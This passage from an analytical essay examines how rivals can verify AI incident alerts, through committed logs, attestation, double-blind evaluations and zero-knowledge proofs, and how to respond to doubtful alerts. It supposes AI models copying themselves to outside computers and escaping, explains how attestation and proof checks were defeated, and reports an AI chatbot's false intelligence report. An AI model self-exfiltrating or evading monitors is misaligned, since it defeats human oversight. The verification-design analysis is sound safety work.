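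A sender could also prepare several logs, commit to each and later open whichever suits it best. If it has to send its commitments to the rival, the rival can count them and notice. But if the sender commits only after an incident, the commitment reveals that an incident has happened. The sender can avoid this by committing at the same hour every day. Daily commitments also make it harder to leave out awkward test results, because the sender has to commit to the results before it knows which ones it will want to hide.

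For a long log, the sender can build a Merkle tree by combining the fingerprints in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on until only one is left. It sends only that final fingerprint. If the log has a million entries, revealing one later requires about 20 other fingerprints to show that the entry was in the log.

The recipient learns more if it chooses which entries to open. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the research institute MIRI, describes a design that keeps the amount of checking low by randomly sampling records the monitored party has already committed to. If 20 of 1,000 entries were false and the recipient could recognise a false one by comparing it with other evidence, opening 100 at random would have an 88% chance of exposing at least one.

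### Signed and timestamped logs

Only the rival that received a plain commitment can be sure of its date, but a signed log can also convince an ally or a review panel. Each entry in the log includes the fingerprint of the previous one, so nobody can change or delete an earlier entry without breaking the chain. The sender signs each entry with a secret key, and an outside timestamping service regularly signs the latest fingerprint together with the time.

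Anyone with the matching public keys can then confirm that the holder of the sender's key approved these entries in this order, and that the entries existed by the certified time. Whoever reads the log learns the contents of the entries the sender shows, and may also learn from the signing times when the sender's staff were busy.

A timestamp proves only that a record existed by a certain date, so a sender could write an account of an accident before the supposed accident took place. The recipient can establish an earliest date as well by sending an unpredictable number each morning for the sender to include in the log, since no entry containing that number can be older than that morning.

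Other failures are harder to prevent. Someone who steals the key can sign false entries. A sender can keep two logs and show different ones to different governments, although the governments would discover this if they compared the latest fingerprints. If nobody records an event, the chain has no gap that would reveal the omission.

Signatures also depend on mathematics that may prove breakable. The unnamed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 could affect older signature schemes, so a new channel would be safer with post-quantum signatures. A recipient that has kept a fingerprint since day 1 doesn't need a signature to know when the fingerprint arrived.

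### Attestation by the hardware

A signature from the sender's staff shows only that the staff approved a record. Attestation is a signed statement by hardware or software about what ran on a machine, and it can show that an agreed program wrote the log without anyone editing the result. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works for AI models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips:

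1. The main processor sets aside a protected area, often called an enclave, and encrypts its memory so that the machine's own operating system can't read it.
2. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the software as it loads.
3. The processor signs that fingerprint with a key that traces back to its manufacturer, and the AI chip adds a signed report on its own state.
4. The remote party checks both signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expected.
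5. The AI chip releases its encryption keys only once these checks have succeeded.

The model's weights, the prompts and the replies stay encrypted or isolated throughout. The remote party learns which program loaded and on what kind of hardware. It doesn't learn whether the program has bugs or whether the data fed into it was genuine. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that it doesn't learn where the machine is either. If the machine was running without these protections when the incident happened, the sender can't attest to it afterwards.

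Researchers have been extending attestation to more useful claims about AI. *Attestable Audits* (2025) runs safety benchmarks inside enclaves so that outsiders can check the results of tests they did not run. *PAL*M* (2026) covers properties of large generative models. Attestation is also used commercially, including in Google's Private AI Compute service. The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed the service and reported problems to Google, which fixed some and was working on others. The service relies on Google's proprietary hardware, so outsiders have to trust Google as well as the mathematics.

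The main weakness of these systems is physical access. Chip makers designed them to protect a customer's data from other software on the machine, including software its operator controls, but not to resist someone who can open the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that manufacturers gave up resistance to physical attacks in exchange for speed, so customers have to rely on the cloud company to guard the building. This is a serious problem between rivals, because the recipient of an attested incident log doubts the party guarding the building.

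Physical attacks are also cheap. Earlier researchers had put the equipment cost at around $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, 2026) spent less than $1,000 by using second-hand parts. They extracted the signing key from an Intel machine that the attestation system rated as fully trustworthy. They could then pass Nvidia's attestation while running AI workloads without protection, and present another computer's attestation as their own. According to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

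Intel (2025) responded that its technology still isn't meant to prevent such physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the memory encryption on current processors with an update. They suggest confirming that a machine is in a secure location, or accepting only listed processors that are known to be in one. Two governments could use a data centre that they both guard. The original accident probably happened elsewhere, but the sender could repeat the test there. Beijing might still object that the keys come from American companies.

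### Letting the recipient question a record

A sender can also keep its record private and let the recipient run an agreed query on it. A test in August 2026 showed that this can work when each side has information to protect. Google wanted to protect the weights of a Gemini model, and outside evaluators wanted to keep their test prompts from Google, because a developer that has seen the prompts can train its model to pass.

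Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused safety prompts from the industry group MLCommons, while Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that attestation let both parties approve the code before the encrypted prompts and weights entered an enclave run by Google. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results of its run. The non-profit OpenMined says in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that its own software managed the submission, approval and running of the evaluations.

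Two rivals could use the same arrangement to deal with selective reporting of test results. In the earlier example, two alarming results put the probability of a hazard at 74% if the sender had run only those two tests, but at 2.5% if it had run ten. Both sides could approve a short program that checks a log against the commitments from previous days, counts the tests in it and outputs only the count. The recipient would learn that the log contained ten tests without seeing any of them.

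The result shows what the approved program computed from the data it received. The check against earlier commitments prevents the sender from supplying a newly edited log, but not from leaving a test out of the original log. The arrangement also has the weaknesses of attestation. The August pilot ran on Google's own hardware, with cooperating parties who were not trying to cheat.

The recipient can learn far more from repeated questions than from any single answer. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one possibility out of 1,024, so the two sides would need to limit the number of questions as well as approve each one. For a very short record, they could do without an enclave and let the recipient's engineer read a page in a guarded room, but the engineer might remember things the question didn't require.

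### Proving a flaw without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof requires neither an enclave nor a chip maker. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) describes the usual version, in which the prover shows that it ran a known program on some input and got a particular output. Software converts the program into a large network of additions and multiplications, and the prover uses its secret input to show that the whole network is consistent. The recipient can check some of these proofs in milliseconds, even when the computation took hours. The recipient learns that the prover has a suitable input, but not what the input is.

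A zero-knowledge proof suits a sender that has found a way to break a program. The program is public, the secret input is the attack, and the output confirms that the attack works. The US defence research agency DARPA funded work on such proofs through its SIEVE programme. DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) describes early results from two companies. Galois took about eight minutes to prove that it had an attack on GRIT, an image converter for the Game Boy Advance. Trail of Bits proved that it could open a smart lock without revealing how. Its proof statements for flaws on the lock's type of processor took up 86 megabytes to 1.1 gigabytes, and a desktop computer verified them in 23 to 256 seconds. *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors* (Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues, 2023), a later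 paper by Trail of Bits and university researchers, showed that such proofs are practical without a program's source code.

Galois then moved on to larger programs. Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cheesecloth*, measured three proofs on a 128-core machine.

| Program with the flaw | Steps of the program covered | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
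| FFmpeg, video software | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL, encryption software | 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

The OpenSSL flaw was Heartbleed, which had let attackers read passwords and keys from servers. The proof revealed some of the instruction types the attack used and an upper limit on its number of steps, but not which part of OpenSSL contained the flaw. All three flaws were already public and had fixes, so these were tests of the method rather than real warnings. The researchers had to divide up FFmpeg by hand to make its proof efficient.

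Zero-knowledge proofs have been getting faster. Galois' *Advancing the State of the Art in Zero Knowledge Proofs* reports that the GRIT proof took 17 minutes in October 2020 and 1 minute 33 seconds in March 2024, an 11-fold improvement.

### Google's proof of a quantum attack

In March 2026 Google used a zero-knowledge proof to support a warning that people might act on. Its researchers had found a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much else, with fewer resources than previously thought. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) explains why Google did not simply announce the result. A cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence, so an unsupported claim that someone can break it could itself be an attack. Publishing the method might have helped attackers.

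The secret was a quantum circuit, meaning a sequence of operations for a quantum computer. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a checking program that took the circuit as its hidden input. The program:

1. computed the circuit's SHA-256 fingerprint and published it;
2. used the circuit itself to generate 9,024 random-looking test inputs;
3. simulated the circuit on every input and confirmed that each answer was correct;
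4. confirmed that the circuit stayed within stated limits on its size and number of operations.

The proof showed that this program had run successfully on a circuit with that fingerprint. One version of the circuit used at most 1,175 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and 2.7 million of the most resource-intensive operations. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would have had at most a 1 in 2¹³⁰ chance of passing all the tests.

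The circuit performs only one step of the attack, adding two points on a curve. Google calculated the resources needed for the whole attack from this step, using a known formula with 28 such additions. Its estimate that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could finish within minutes also depends on assumptions about future hardware, which the proof didn't cover.

Generating the tests from the secret circuit stopped Google from choosing easy ones. An AI developer could likewise derive its test prompts from a committed record, but this would fail if it ran only two tests. In the earlier example, two tests on a safe system both give alarming results 1% of the time. Before committing, the developer could therefore keep changing a character in its record and drawing new prompts until both tests gave alarming results, which would take about 100 attempts on average. Google could not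 do this because the odds against success on each attempt were too extreme. The recipient could prevent it by supplying a random number after the commitment and requiring the developer to derive the prompts from both the record and the number.

Two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits produced a proof that appeared to beat Google's. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the company had exploited mistakes in Google's checking program rather than found a better quantum method. The program reported zero resource-intensive operations for a circuit that used nearly six million, and Google's verification software accepted the false proof. Google has since corrected the program, and the mistakes did not affect Google's scientific claims.

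The proof correctly showed that the program had run and printed those numbers. A recipient that accepts a zero-knowledge proof is therefore trusting whoever wrote the program, and has to examine the code as carefully as it would have examined the evidence. Trail of Bits could find the mistakes only because Google had published the code. The final stage of Google's proof also relied on elliptic curves, so a large enough quantum computer could forge it, as Google's paper acknowledges.

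Nobody has yet given a comparable demonstration for an accident involving a leading AI model. Google's proof covered billions of processor steps, over a thousand times as many as the OpenSSL proof. But a language model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it writes. Specialised proof systems can handle such arithmetic more efficiently than general ones. Even so, the first choice in MIRI's design is to re-run sampled computations on isolated machines, with zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative second choice if they mature.

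### Genuine records of a staged event

A developer could produce a convincing false alarm by making the event happen. For example, it could instruct a model to copy itself to an outside computer, then let the monitors raise the alarm and record everything. The claim that the model had acted on its own would be false, but the record would be genuine, so the commitment would match, the signatures would be valid, the attested program would have written the log, and a zero-knowledge proof about that log would be correct.

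Inventing a record or editing it later is easier than staging an event, and these tools can catch it. They can't separate a staged event from a real one if both leave the same record. Suppose 600 of the 900 false alerts in the alert game rest on invented or edited records, and the other 300 on staged events. If the tools catch all 600, the probability of a hazard rises from 10% to 25%, enough to justify a pause. If the senders of those 600 alerts all switch to staging events, it falls back to 10%.

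Whether they would switch depends on the cost of staging an accident. If it cost 3 in staff time and computing, a sender that gained 10 from the recipient's pause would still have a net gain of 7. If it cost more than 10, including the risk that one of the engineers would reveal the scheme, the sender would give up. Record tools can therefore deter false alerts as a matching pause does, by making them unprofitable.

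The tools protect the entries in the log, but they can't show that none are missing, because an attested program can record only the machines it is connected to. If a developer ran eight more tests on a machine outside the system, the approved program's count would be accurate for the connected machines but misleading about the total. The recipient would need a reliable list of the sender's computers to rule this out.

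Even a complete and accurate log may not establish what caused an incident. It can show that an engineer changed the model's instructions 25 minutes before the model copied itself, but not whether the model would have done so anyway. An experiment would be better evidence. The sender could let the recipient choose the conditions and re-run the test under supervision, 100 times with the changed instructions and 100 times without. If the model copied itself in 30 runs with the change and none without it, the change would be the likely cause. A failure that persisted under the recipient's own instructions would also be harder to dismiss as staged.

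### When better proof helps a spy

Any evidence that reassures a rival may also reveal something to it. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argues that this problem gets worse as monitoring gets better. He was writing about an imagined US–China agreement to declare large training runs, but incident alerts have much in common with it.

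He argues that a better monitor can make an agreement less likely. The access that lets one side confirm what the other is doing also exposes things the first side could exploit, and better analysis extracts more from the same data. For example, a series of innocuous attestations could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images, power use and hiring. A rival can also store the data until it has better AI to analyse it. In his account, the monitored side responds by restricting access, which leaves more doubt, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand even more intrusive checks.

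Daley illustrates the last step with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. Governments could get stuck in the same way over how many log entries to open.

Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability, which means the sender should be able to separate the fact the recipient needs from the secrets around it, and to check what the recipient collected, kept and passed on. A more optimistic essay in Lawfare argues that private computation could let the United States and China verify each other's compliance with an AI treaty without giving away secrets. Daley accepts that a well-designed zero-knowledge proof can limit what the exchange itself reveals, but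 he thinks it remains conjecture whether a whole monitoring system could do the same against a state, which can combine the answers with everything else it knows.

How far a sender can meet this requirement depends on what it is trying to prove. It can easily separate the number of tests in a log from their contents, and a fixed daily commitment does not reveal when the laboratory is busy. Alerts are also easier than Daley's case in one respect, because a sender discloses information only occasionally and decides when to begin.

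As far as anyone has shown, Google's quantum proof revealed nothing about the circuit beyond the published limits. Yet about two months later, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) presented an open design with about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer resource-intensive operations. Craig Gidney, who had found the original improvement at Google, explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that the key technique was already in one of the team's earlier papers, so it is hard to tell how much the proof contributed to the open design.

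Gidney would have expected the secret to come out soon anyway. Announcing a hidden solution draws people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists can make it much easier to find. A hostile government also learns from the proof whom to threaten for the details. Gidney now favours open publication. Google wanted to prove that an attack needing fewer resources existed, but that fact was part of what made the secret valuable, and any proof would have revealed it.

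Anthropic and OpenAI would have faced the same difficulty if they had tried to prove their cryptographic discoveries in December, because they would have had to state what they were proving. If their attacks were practical enough to run, they could have proved that at least one of ten listed algorithms was weak without identifying it. This would have given outsiders more reason to believe the warning, but it would also have shown attackers which ten algorithms to examine.

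The cause of an AI accident may be the hardest thing to disclose without revealing secrets. If a secret training method made the model fail, the recipient needs to know whether it uses the same method, and the sender can't tell it without naming the method. Each side could submit a description of its methods to an approved program that told only the recipient whether they matched. But a match would reveal that the sender uses the method too. A dishonest recipient could also submit a method it had only heard about to find out whether the sender was using it, unless the program checked the submission against records the recipient had committed to earlier.

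## Deciding what to do before an alert is confirmed

Checks and proofs take time, and a recipient may have to respond without them. It then risks acting on a false alert or ignoring a true one. In the alert game, a recipient loses 20 by pausing needlessly and 100 by ignoring a true alert, which is 80 more than it would lose by pausing. That extra loss equals four needless pauses, so the recipient should pause only if it gets at most four false alerts for each true one, which is the 20% threshold expressed as a ratio.

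If half of senders are honest, 1,000 situations produce 100 true alerts and 450 false ones. Pausing after all 550 would lead to a loss of 11,000, compared with 10,000 for ignoring them all. A recipient that can only pause or carry on should therefore carry on, although it will ignore 100 true alerts.

### The warning Stalin ignored

On 3 April 1941 the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, wrote a short message to the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin. Churchill told him that Germany had started moving three tank divisions from Romania to southern Poland in March, when it thought it had secured Yugoslavia, and had reversed the move after a coup in Belgrade. This implied that Hitler planned to attack the Soviet Union. The British ambassador, Stafford Cripps, did not deliver the message until 19 April. Germany invaded on 22 June and caught Soviet forces largely unprepared.

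The warning was true, but Britain had an obvious interest in sending it. Britain was fighting Germany with few allies and would gain enormously if the Soviet Union joined the war, which Stalin suspected it of trying to bring about. To him, Churchill looked like the strategic sender who always raises the alarm. Cripps had made matters worse the day before he delivered the message, by telling Soviet officials that Britain might be tempted to make peace with Germany if the war dragged on. Churchill also hid his best evidence, the decoded German messages that revealed the tank movements, by crediting a trusted agent instead.

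A warning from a sender with a motive to lie is uninformative, but it may still be true. If Britain would have sent Stalin the same warning whatever Germany was planning, he should have kept his earlier estimate of the danger and looked for other evidence, such as German tanks in Poland.

Stalin also rejected warnings from his own spies, so Britain's interest in drawing him into the war can't fully explain his mistake. Less than a week before the German invasion, he dismissed a report from a Soviet source in the German air ministry as disinformation. He hoped to postpone the war and feared that mobilising would provoke it, so acting on a false warning seemed very dangerous.

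Washington also mishandled a true warning in 1950. China warned it through India's ambassador in Beijing that Chinese troops would enter the Korean War if American forces crossed the 38th parallel. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) points out that Washington did not ask Beijing whether to take such warnings seriously, with disastrous results. Beijing could have given the same answer if it were bluffing, but asking would have taken little effort.

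### A smaller response to a doubtful alert

An AI developer has options between a full pause and doing nothing, just as Stalin could have dispersed and hidden his aircraft without mobilising the whole army. Suppose the developer loses 3 by temporarily cutting its most capable models off from outside networks, but this prevents 20 of the 100 it would lose if the hazard is real. The precaution is worthwhile if the probability of a hazard is at least 3 ÷ 20, or 15%. If half of senders are honest, an alert raises that probability to 18%, which justifies the precaution but not a pause.

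| Response at 18% | Cost of the response | Average harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Take the precaution | 3 | 14.5 | 17.5 |
| Pause | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The precaution saves only about 0.6 per alert because it doesn't prevent most of the harm. But it lets the recipient act on alerts from a sender it hardly trusts. The recipient needs to be only 37% confident that the sender is honest to take the precaution, compared with 56% to pause when the precaution isn't available. Having the precaution available raises the threshold at which a pause is the best response from 20% to about 21%.

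*Mobile Alert and Warning in the United States and Japan* describes a workshop at which a participant suggested a similar approach for public warnings, with messages that gradually intensify through green, yellow and red levels. Participants in an earlier workshop in Japan had argued that authorities should send alerts even if some turn out to be a "swing and miss". Such false alarms are easier to accept when a yellow alert requires little action.

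If a check is available, a short pause can be better than either the precaution or a long pause. Suppose the full pause lasts 20 days, the recipient loses 1 for each day it pauses, and a reliable check takes two days. A recipient that pauses while it checks loses 2 if the alert is false and 20 if it is true, or 5.2 on average if the alert has an 18% chance of being true. Pausing to check would be worthwhile for any alert with more than a 2.4% chance of being true.

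These figures assume that stopping for two days costs only a tenth as much as stopping for 20. But interrupting and restarting a large training run may be expensive however brief the stop. If even a two-day stop cost 10, the alert would need an 11% chance of being true to justify it. And if no check can settle the question in two days, the recipient will have borne the cost of stopping and will face the same decision again.

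### What a liar gains from a small response

A small response also reduces what a sender can gain by lying. In the alert game, the sender gains half of what the recipient loses from a needless pause. If the same proportion applies to the precaution, the sender gains 1.5 from a successful lie instead of 10. If the recipient discovers half of all lies, a penalty of 3 is enough to deter lying when the recipient takes the precaution, compared with 20 when it pauses.

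Precautions do less to strengthen reputation as a deterrent, because a sender whose alerts produce only precautions benefits less from being believed and so has less to lose if it is no longer trusted. If the precaution also averts a fifth of the sender's own loss from a real hazard, trust is worth 3 to the sender instead of 16. But the prospect of losing that trust deters a lie once the chance of discovery reaches 50%, down from 62.5% when the recipient responds with a full pause.

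A patient liar could still send many false alerts and gain a little from each. Ten needless two-day pauses would hurt the recipient as much as one 20-day pause. After, say, two alerts in a row had failed its checks, the recipient could stop responding automatically and ask for evidence before acting on the next. That would limit the liar's gain, but it would also delay the response if the next alert were true.

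### When the first step comes too late

Some hazards cause harm before a check is finished. The table compares a recipient that keeps working until the check is finished with one that pauses at once and resumes if the alert proves false. The assumptions are that harm builds up at a steady rate, a check takes two days and the probability of a hazard is 18%.

| Time in which a real hazard does all its harm | Average loss if the recipient checks first | Average loss if it pauses while checking |
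|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| 10 days | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| 4 days | 12.7 | 5.3 |
| 2 days or less | 18.2 | 5.3 |

It hardly matters whether a recipient checks an alert or acts on it first when the hazard is slow. But if the hazard unfolds in two days or less, a recipient that checks first does no better than one that ignores the alert.

The network precaution is a poor answer to a fast incident, because it only reduces the loss from 100 to 80 even when it works as planned. It may also come too late. At a probability of 18%, the precaution is no longer worthwhile if the chance of the harm being done before it is in place exceeds about 17%. If copies of an escaped model doubled every six hours, ten copies would become 2,560 in two days, and blocking the addresses of the original ten would achieve little.

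Around midnight before the German invasion of 1941, Moscow took the precaution of ordering its border districts to disperse and camouflage their aircraft before dawn. Many units got the order too late or not at all, and on the first day Germany destroyed well over a thousand Soviet planes, many of them on the ground.

A government can save time by deciding in advance who may order each response. It could let a duty officer disconnect a model from outside networks but let only ministers order a long pause. This would lead to some needless disconnections, which is tolerable if the loss from each is 3 but not if it is 20.

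### How repeated false alarms affect the response

A recipient that responds to doubtful alerts will respond to many false ones, and may gradually stop paying attention. *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness* reports such a decline in magpies in Western Australia, measured by the share of time they spent on the lookout when researchers played them eight recorded alarm calls in a row.

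| | After the first call | After the eighth call |
|---|---|---|
| No snake present | 59.4% | 9.1% |
| Snake present | 71.6% | 56.1% |

The magpies' vigilance fell by about 85% over repeated calls when there was no snake, but showed no detectable difference between the first and last calls when there was one. The figures after the eighth call are uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way, which is much smaller than the gap between the two conditions. Because the birds kept responding when they had evidence of a threat, tiring of the sound does not fully explain the decline. Magpies are only a loose guide to how governments behave, but an alert that comes with some evidence may similarly hold a recipient's attention for longer.

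Studies of how false alarms affect drivers' responses to warnings have had mixed results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports experiments in which people watched road scenes and heard warning sounds. The second experiment included false alarms, and participants ignored the sounds whether the system was fairly reliable or not. Some earlier simulator studies had also found that drivers comply less with systems prone to false alarms, but others had found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. One found a benefit, because drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

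A recipient has good reason to discount a sender's alerts after false alarms, but it makes a mistake if it discounts an alert with much better evidence just as heavily. Officials can read the evidence and ask why the last alarm was false, whereas drivers had a second or two to react to a sound.

### A false report that looked official

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong, and it nearly led American forces to board the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

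Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that, according to CNN's four anonymous sources, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst also had AI write up the result in the military's usual report format, which apparently made the analysis look more reliable than it was.

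Military aircraft were already in the air, and two of the sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. Officials then re-examined the intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation. CNN did not say what the ship was carrying or where it was going, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source thought the report had "almost started a war", but nobody can know how Beijing would have reacted. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN.

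Nothing in these accounts suggests that the analyst meant to deceive anyone with this false alarm. It stayed within one government, where readers had little reason to suspect the analyst's motives and could examine the classified evidence. A rival that received the same conclusion in an alert would have had more reason to doubt it and no way to examine that evidence.

The review worked because the forces had taken only steps they could reverse. They could recall the aircraft, but if the boarding party had reached the ship, a correction could not have undone the confrontation. Even reversible steps carry risks between rivals, because a crew that sees military aircraft approaching may react before anyone recalls the aircraft.

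The error also shows a danger of letting AI draft alerts. If a sender's AI misreads a log and then writes the alert, that alert may look as careful as one that engineers have checked. Schuler notes that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. A sender could at least mark which findings came from AI and have a person compare them with the original records, though this would take time, which is scarce in a fast-moving incident.

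### Calls that went unanswered

The American and Chinese presidents have had a telephone link since 1998, and the two countries' defence ministries have had one since 2008. Freeman and McFarland describe how rarely such links have worked in a crisis. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which Washington said was an accident, President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Bill Clinton's call for several days. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the US ambassador. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call because, his ministry said, Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere".

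Chinese leaders object to crisis hotlines for several reasons, according to Freeman and McFarland. They think rules for handling dangerous encounters legitimise the American military operations near China that Beijing wants to stop. On this view, a hotline is like giving seatbelts to speeders, because it lets the United States take more risks. Chinese strategists also see crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, and a quick conversation might waste those chances. And Beijing would rather address what it sees as the root cause of instability, Washington's refusal to respect China's political system and core interests.

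Beijing could apply the speeding objection to AI. If it thinks American developers are reckless, it may see an incident channel as a way for them to continue with fewer consequences. But an AI alert could also contain information China needs to protect itself, such as a warning that a model has reached Chinese computers. The call that did work, in autumn 2020, also gave China information relevant to its own security. China feared an imminent American attack, and unofficial contacts had passed its concerns to the Pentagon. General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, then reassured his Chinese counterpart.

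Some of the silence comes from how China's government works. Junior officials who talk directly to a foreign government risk accusations of foreign influence, so nobody wants to respond until the top leadership has agreed on a position. Freeman and McFarland write that this may take days or longer. The people who received an unanswered alert might therefore believe it but lack permission to reply.

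Christian Ruhl, a researcher on global risks, has suggested a text-based hotline that can confirm receipt without a formal reply. A junior official could then acknowledge an alert without committing the government to anything. The sender would know that its message had arrived, but not whether anyone was acting on it. In 2016, for example, a Chinese ship that had seized an American underwater drone acknowledged radio messages asking for its return and then ignored them.

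### What an alert could contain

The two governments could agree on a format that lets the recipient act on part of an alert while it checks the rest. An alert about an escaped model might look like this:

| Part of the alert | Example |
|---|---|
| What happened | Copies of one of our models are on at least two outside computers |
| Confidence | 90% that the copies exist, 40% that the model made them without human help |
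| Not yet checked | Whether there are more copies |
| Requested action | Suspend training of similar models for two weeks |
| Next report | Within 72 hours, even if nothing has changed |

Separating the facts from the request is useful because the sender's bias mostly affects the request. A recipient that thinks a two-week suspension would mainly help the sender can reject it and still search for copies. But the sender may know best which response works, and a recipient that has to design its own may lose time. Leaving out the request also doesn't hide the sender's interest. Stalin thought he knew what Britain wanted even though Churchill asked for nothing in his message.

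When a sender states how confident it is in an alert, the recipient can match its response to the evidence. Suppose an honest sender issues 100 alerts. It marks 40 as likely, of which 32 are true, and 60 as possible, of which 6 are true. Without the labels, each alert has a 38% chance of being true, and the recipient should pause after every one, for a total loss of 2,000. With the labels, it should pause only after the 40 likely ones. The total loss then falls to 1,400, with 800 from the pauses and 600 from the six hazards it ignores.

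A biased sender would mark everything as likely. An alert can also have low confidence because it was sent early. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* notes that the earlier drivers get an alert, the more likely it is that the threat will disappear and the alert will prove false. A rule that allowed only high-confidence alerts would prevent some of these false alarms but delay the warnings recipients most need.

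Follow-up deadlines make it harder for a liar to raise an alarm and then say no more. Suppose senders with a real hazard supply further evidence on time in 80% of cases, and senders without one do so in 30%. If the initial chance that the hazard is real is 18%, it rises to 37% when the evidence arrives on time and falls to 6% when it doesn't. But investigators under pressure may guess at a cause and then find it embarrassing to change their minds. A deadline for reporting what they know so far would be safer than one for explaining the incident.

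Senders should be able to correct an alert without penalty, because a correction made while the recipient is still pausing prevents further losses. If the recipient loses 1 unit for each day of a 20-day pause, a correction on day 3 prevents 17 of the 20 units of loss. *Effectiveness of wireless emergency alerts for social distancing against COVID-19 in Korea*, citing earlier research, advises governments to explain why they sent a mistaken warning, since frequent false alarms damage their credibility. A liar could abuse penalty-free corrections by raising a false alarm, gaining three days while the recipient pauses, and then blaming a faulty monitor.

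A shared record of how alerts turned out would help expose inflated confidence and repeated excuses of this kind, but it would take a long time to become useful if incidents were rare. Suppose two senders each claim 90% confidence in their alerts, but one is right about 90% of the time and the other only half the time. After five alerts from each, there is still a 19% chance that the exaggerating sender has been right at least four times, and an 8% chance that the accurate one has been right three times or fewer.

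The governments would also disagree about some outcomes. If the recipient pauses and nothing happens, the alert may have been false or the pause may have prevented the harm. The record would need a category for unresolved cases, and a sender could try to have its false alerts classified as unresolved. The record would also show each side how good the other is at detecting its own failures, which both may want to keep secret.

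### Slowing down together when cheating comes to light late

Some warnings are about the speed of development itself, and the sensible response is for both sides to slow down for years. Each side then has to worry that the other will secretly break the agreement. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out how quickly each side must be able to detect a violation for the slowdown to last.

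In one model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. While either firm's deployed system is ahead of safety research, a disaster may strike at any time and end both firms' profits. Otherwise, there is no danger. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does. The firms can both race, or both keep pace with safety research.

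A firm deploys its new systems only after a delay, and its rival can't see its progress until it deploys them. A firm that breaks the agreement can therefore build a lead before its rival notices and starts to race too. A longer delay makes the lead larger and more profitable.

Invented numbers can illustrate the model's conditions. Suppose a firm's profit grows 20% a year when it races and shrinks 10% a year when its rival races. Firms discount future profits at 30% a year, and safety research advances at half the speed of racing. The annual risk of disaster is constant whenever a deployed system is ahead of safety research.

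| Annual risk of disaster when ahead of safety research | Longest delay at which a joint slowdown can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | No delay is short enough |
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 7.5% | 2 years 8 months |
| 9% | About 6 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

A firm that could hide its progress for a year would break the agreement if the risk were 5.5%, because it would gain a lead worth six months of racing before its rival responded. If the risk were 7.5%, the danger would outweigh that lead.

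A believable warning could therefore make a joint slowdown possible without better monitoring. If the warning raised both firms' estimate of the annual risk from 4% to 7.5%, each firm would prefer to keep pace with safety research as long as it expected to detect cheating within 2 years and 8 months. But a sender that wants a slowdown therefore has a reason to exaggerate the risk. If the rival later concluded that the risk was only 4%, it would start racing again.

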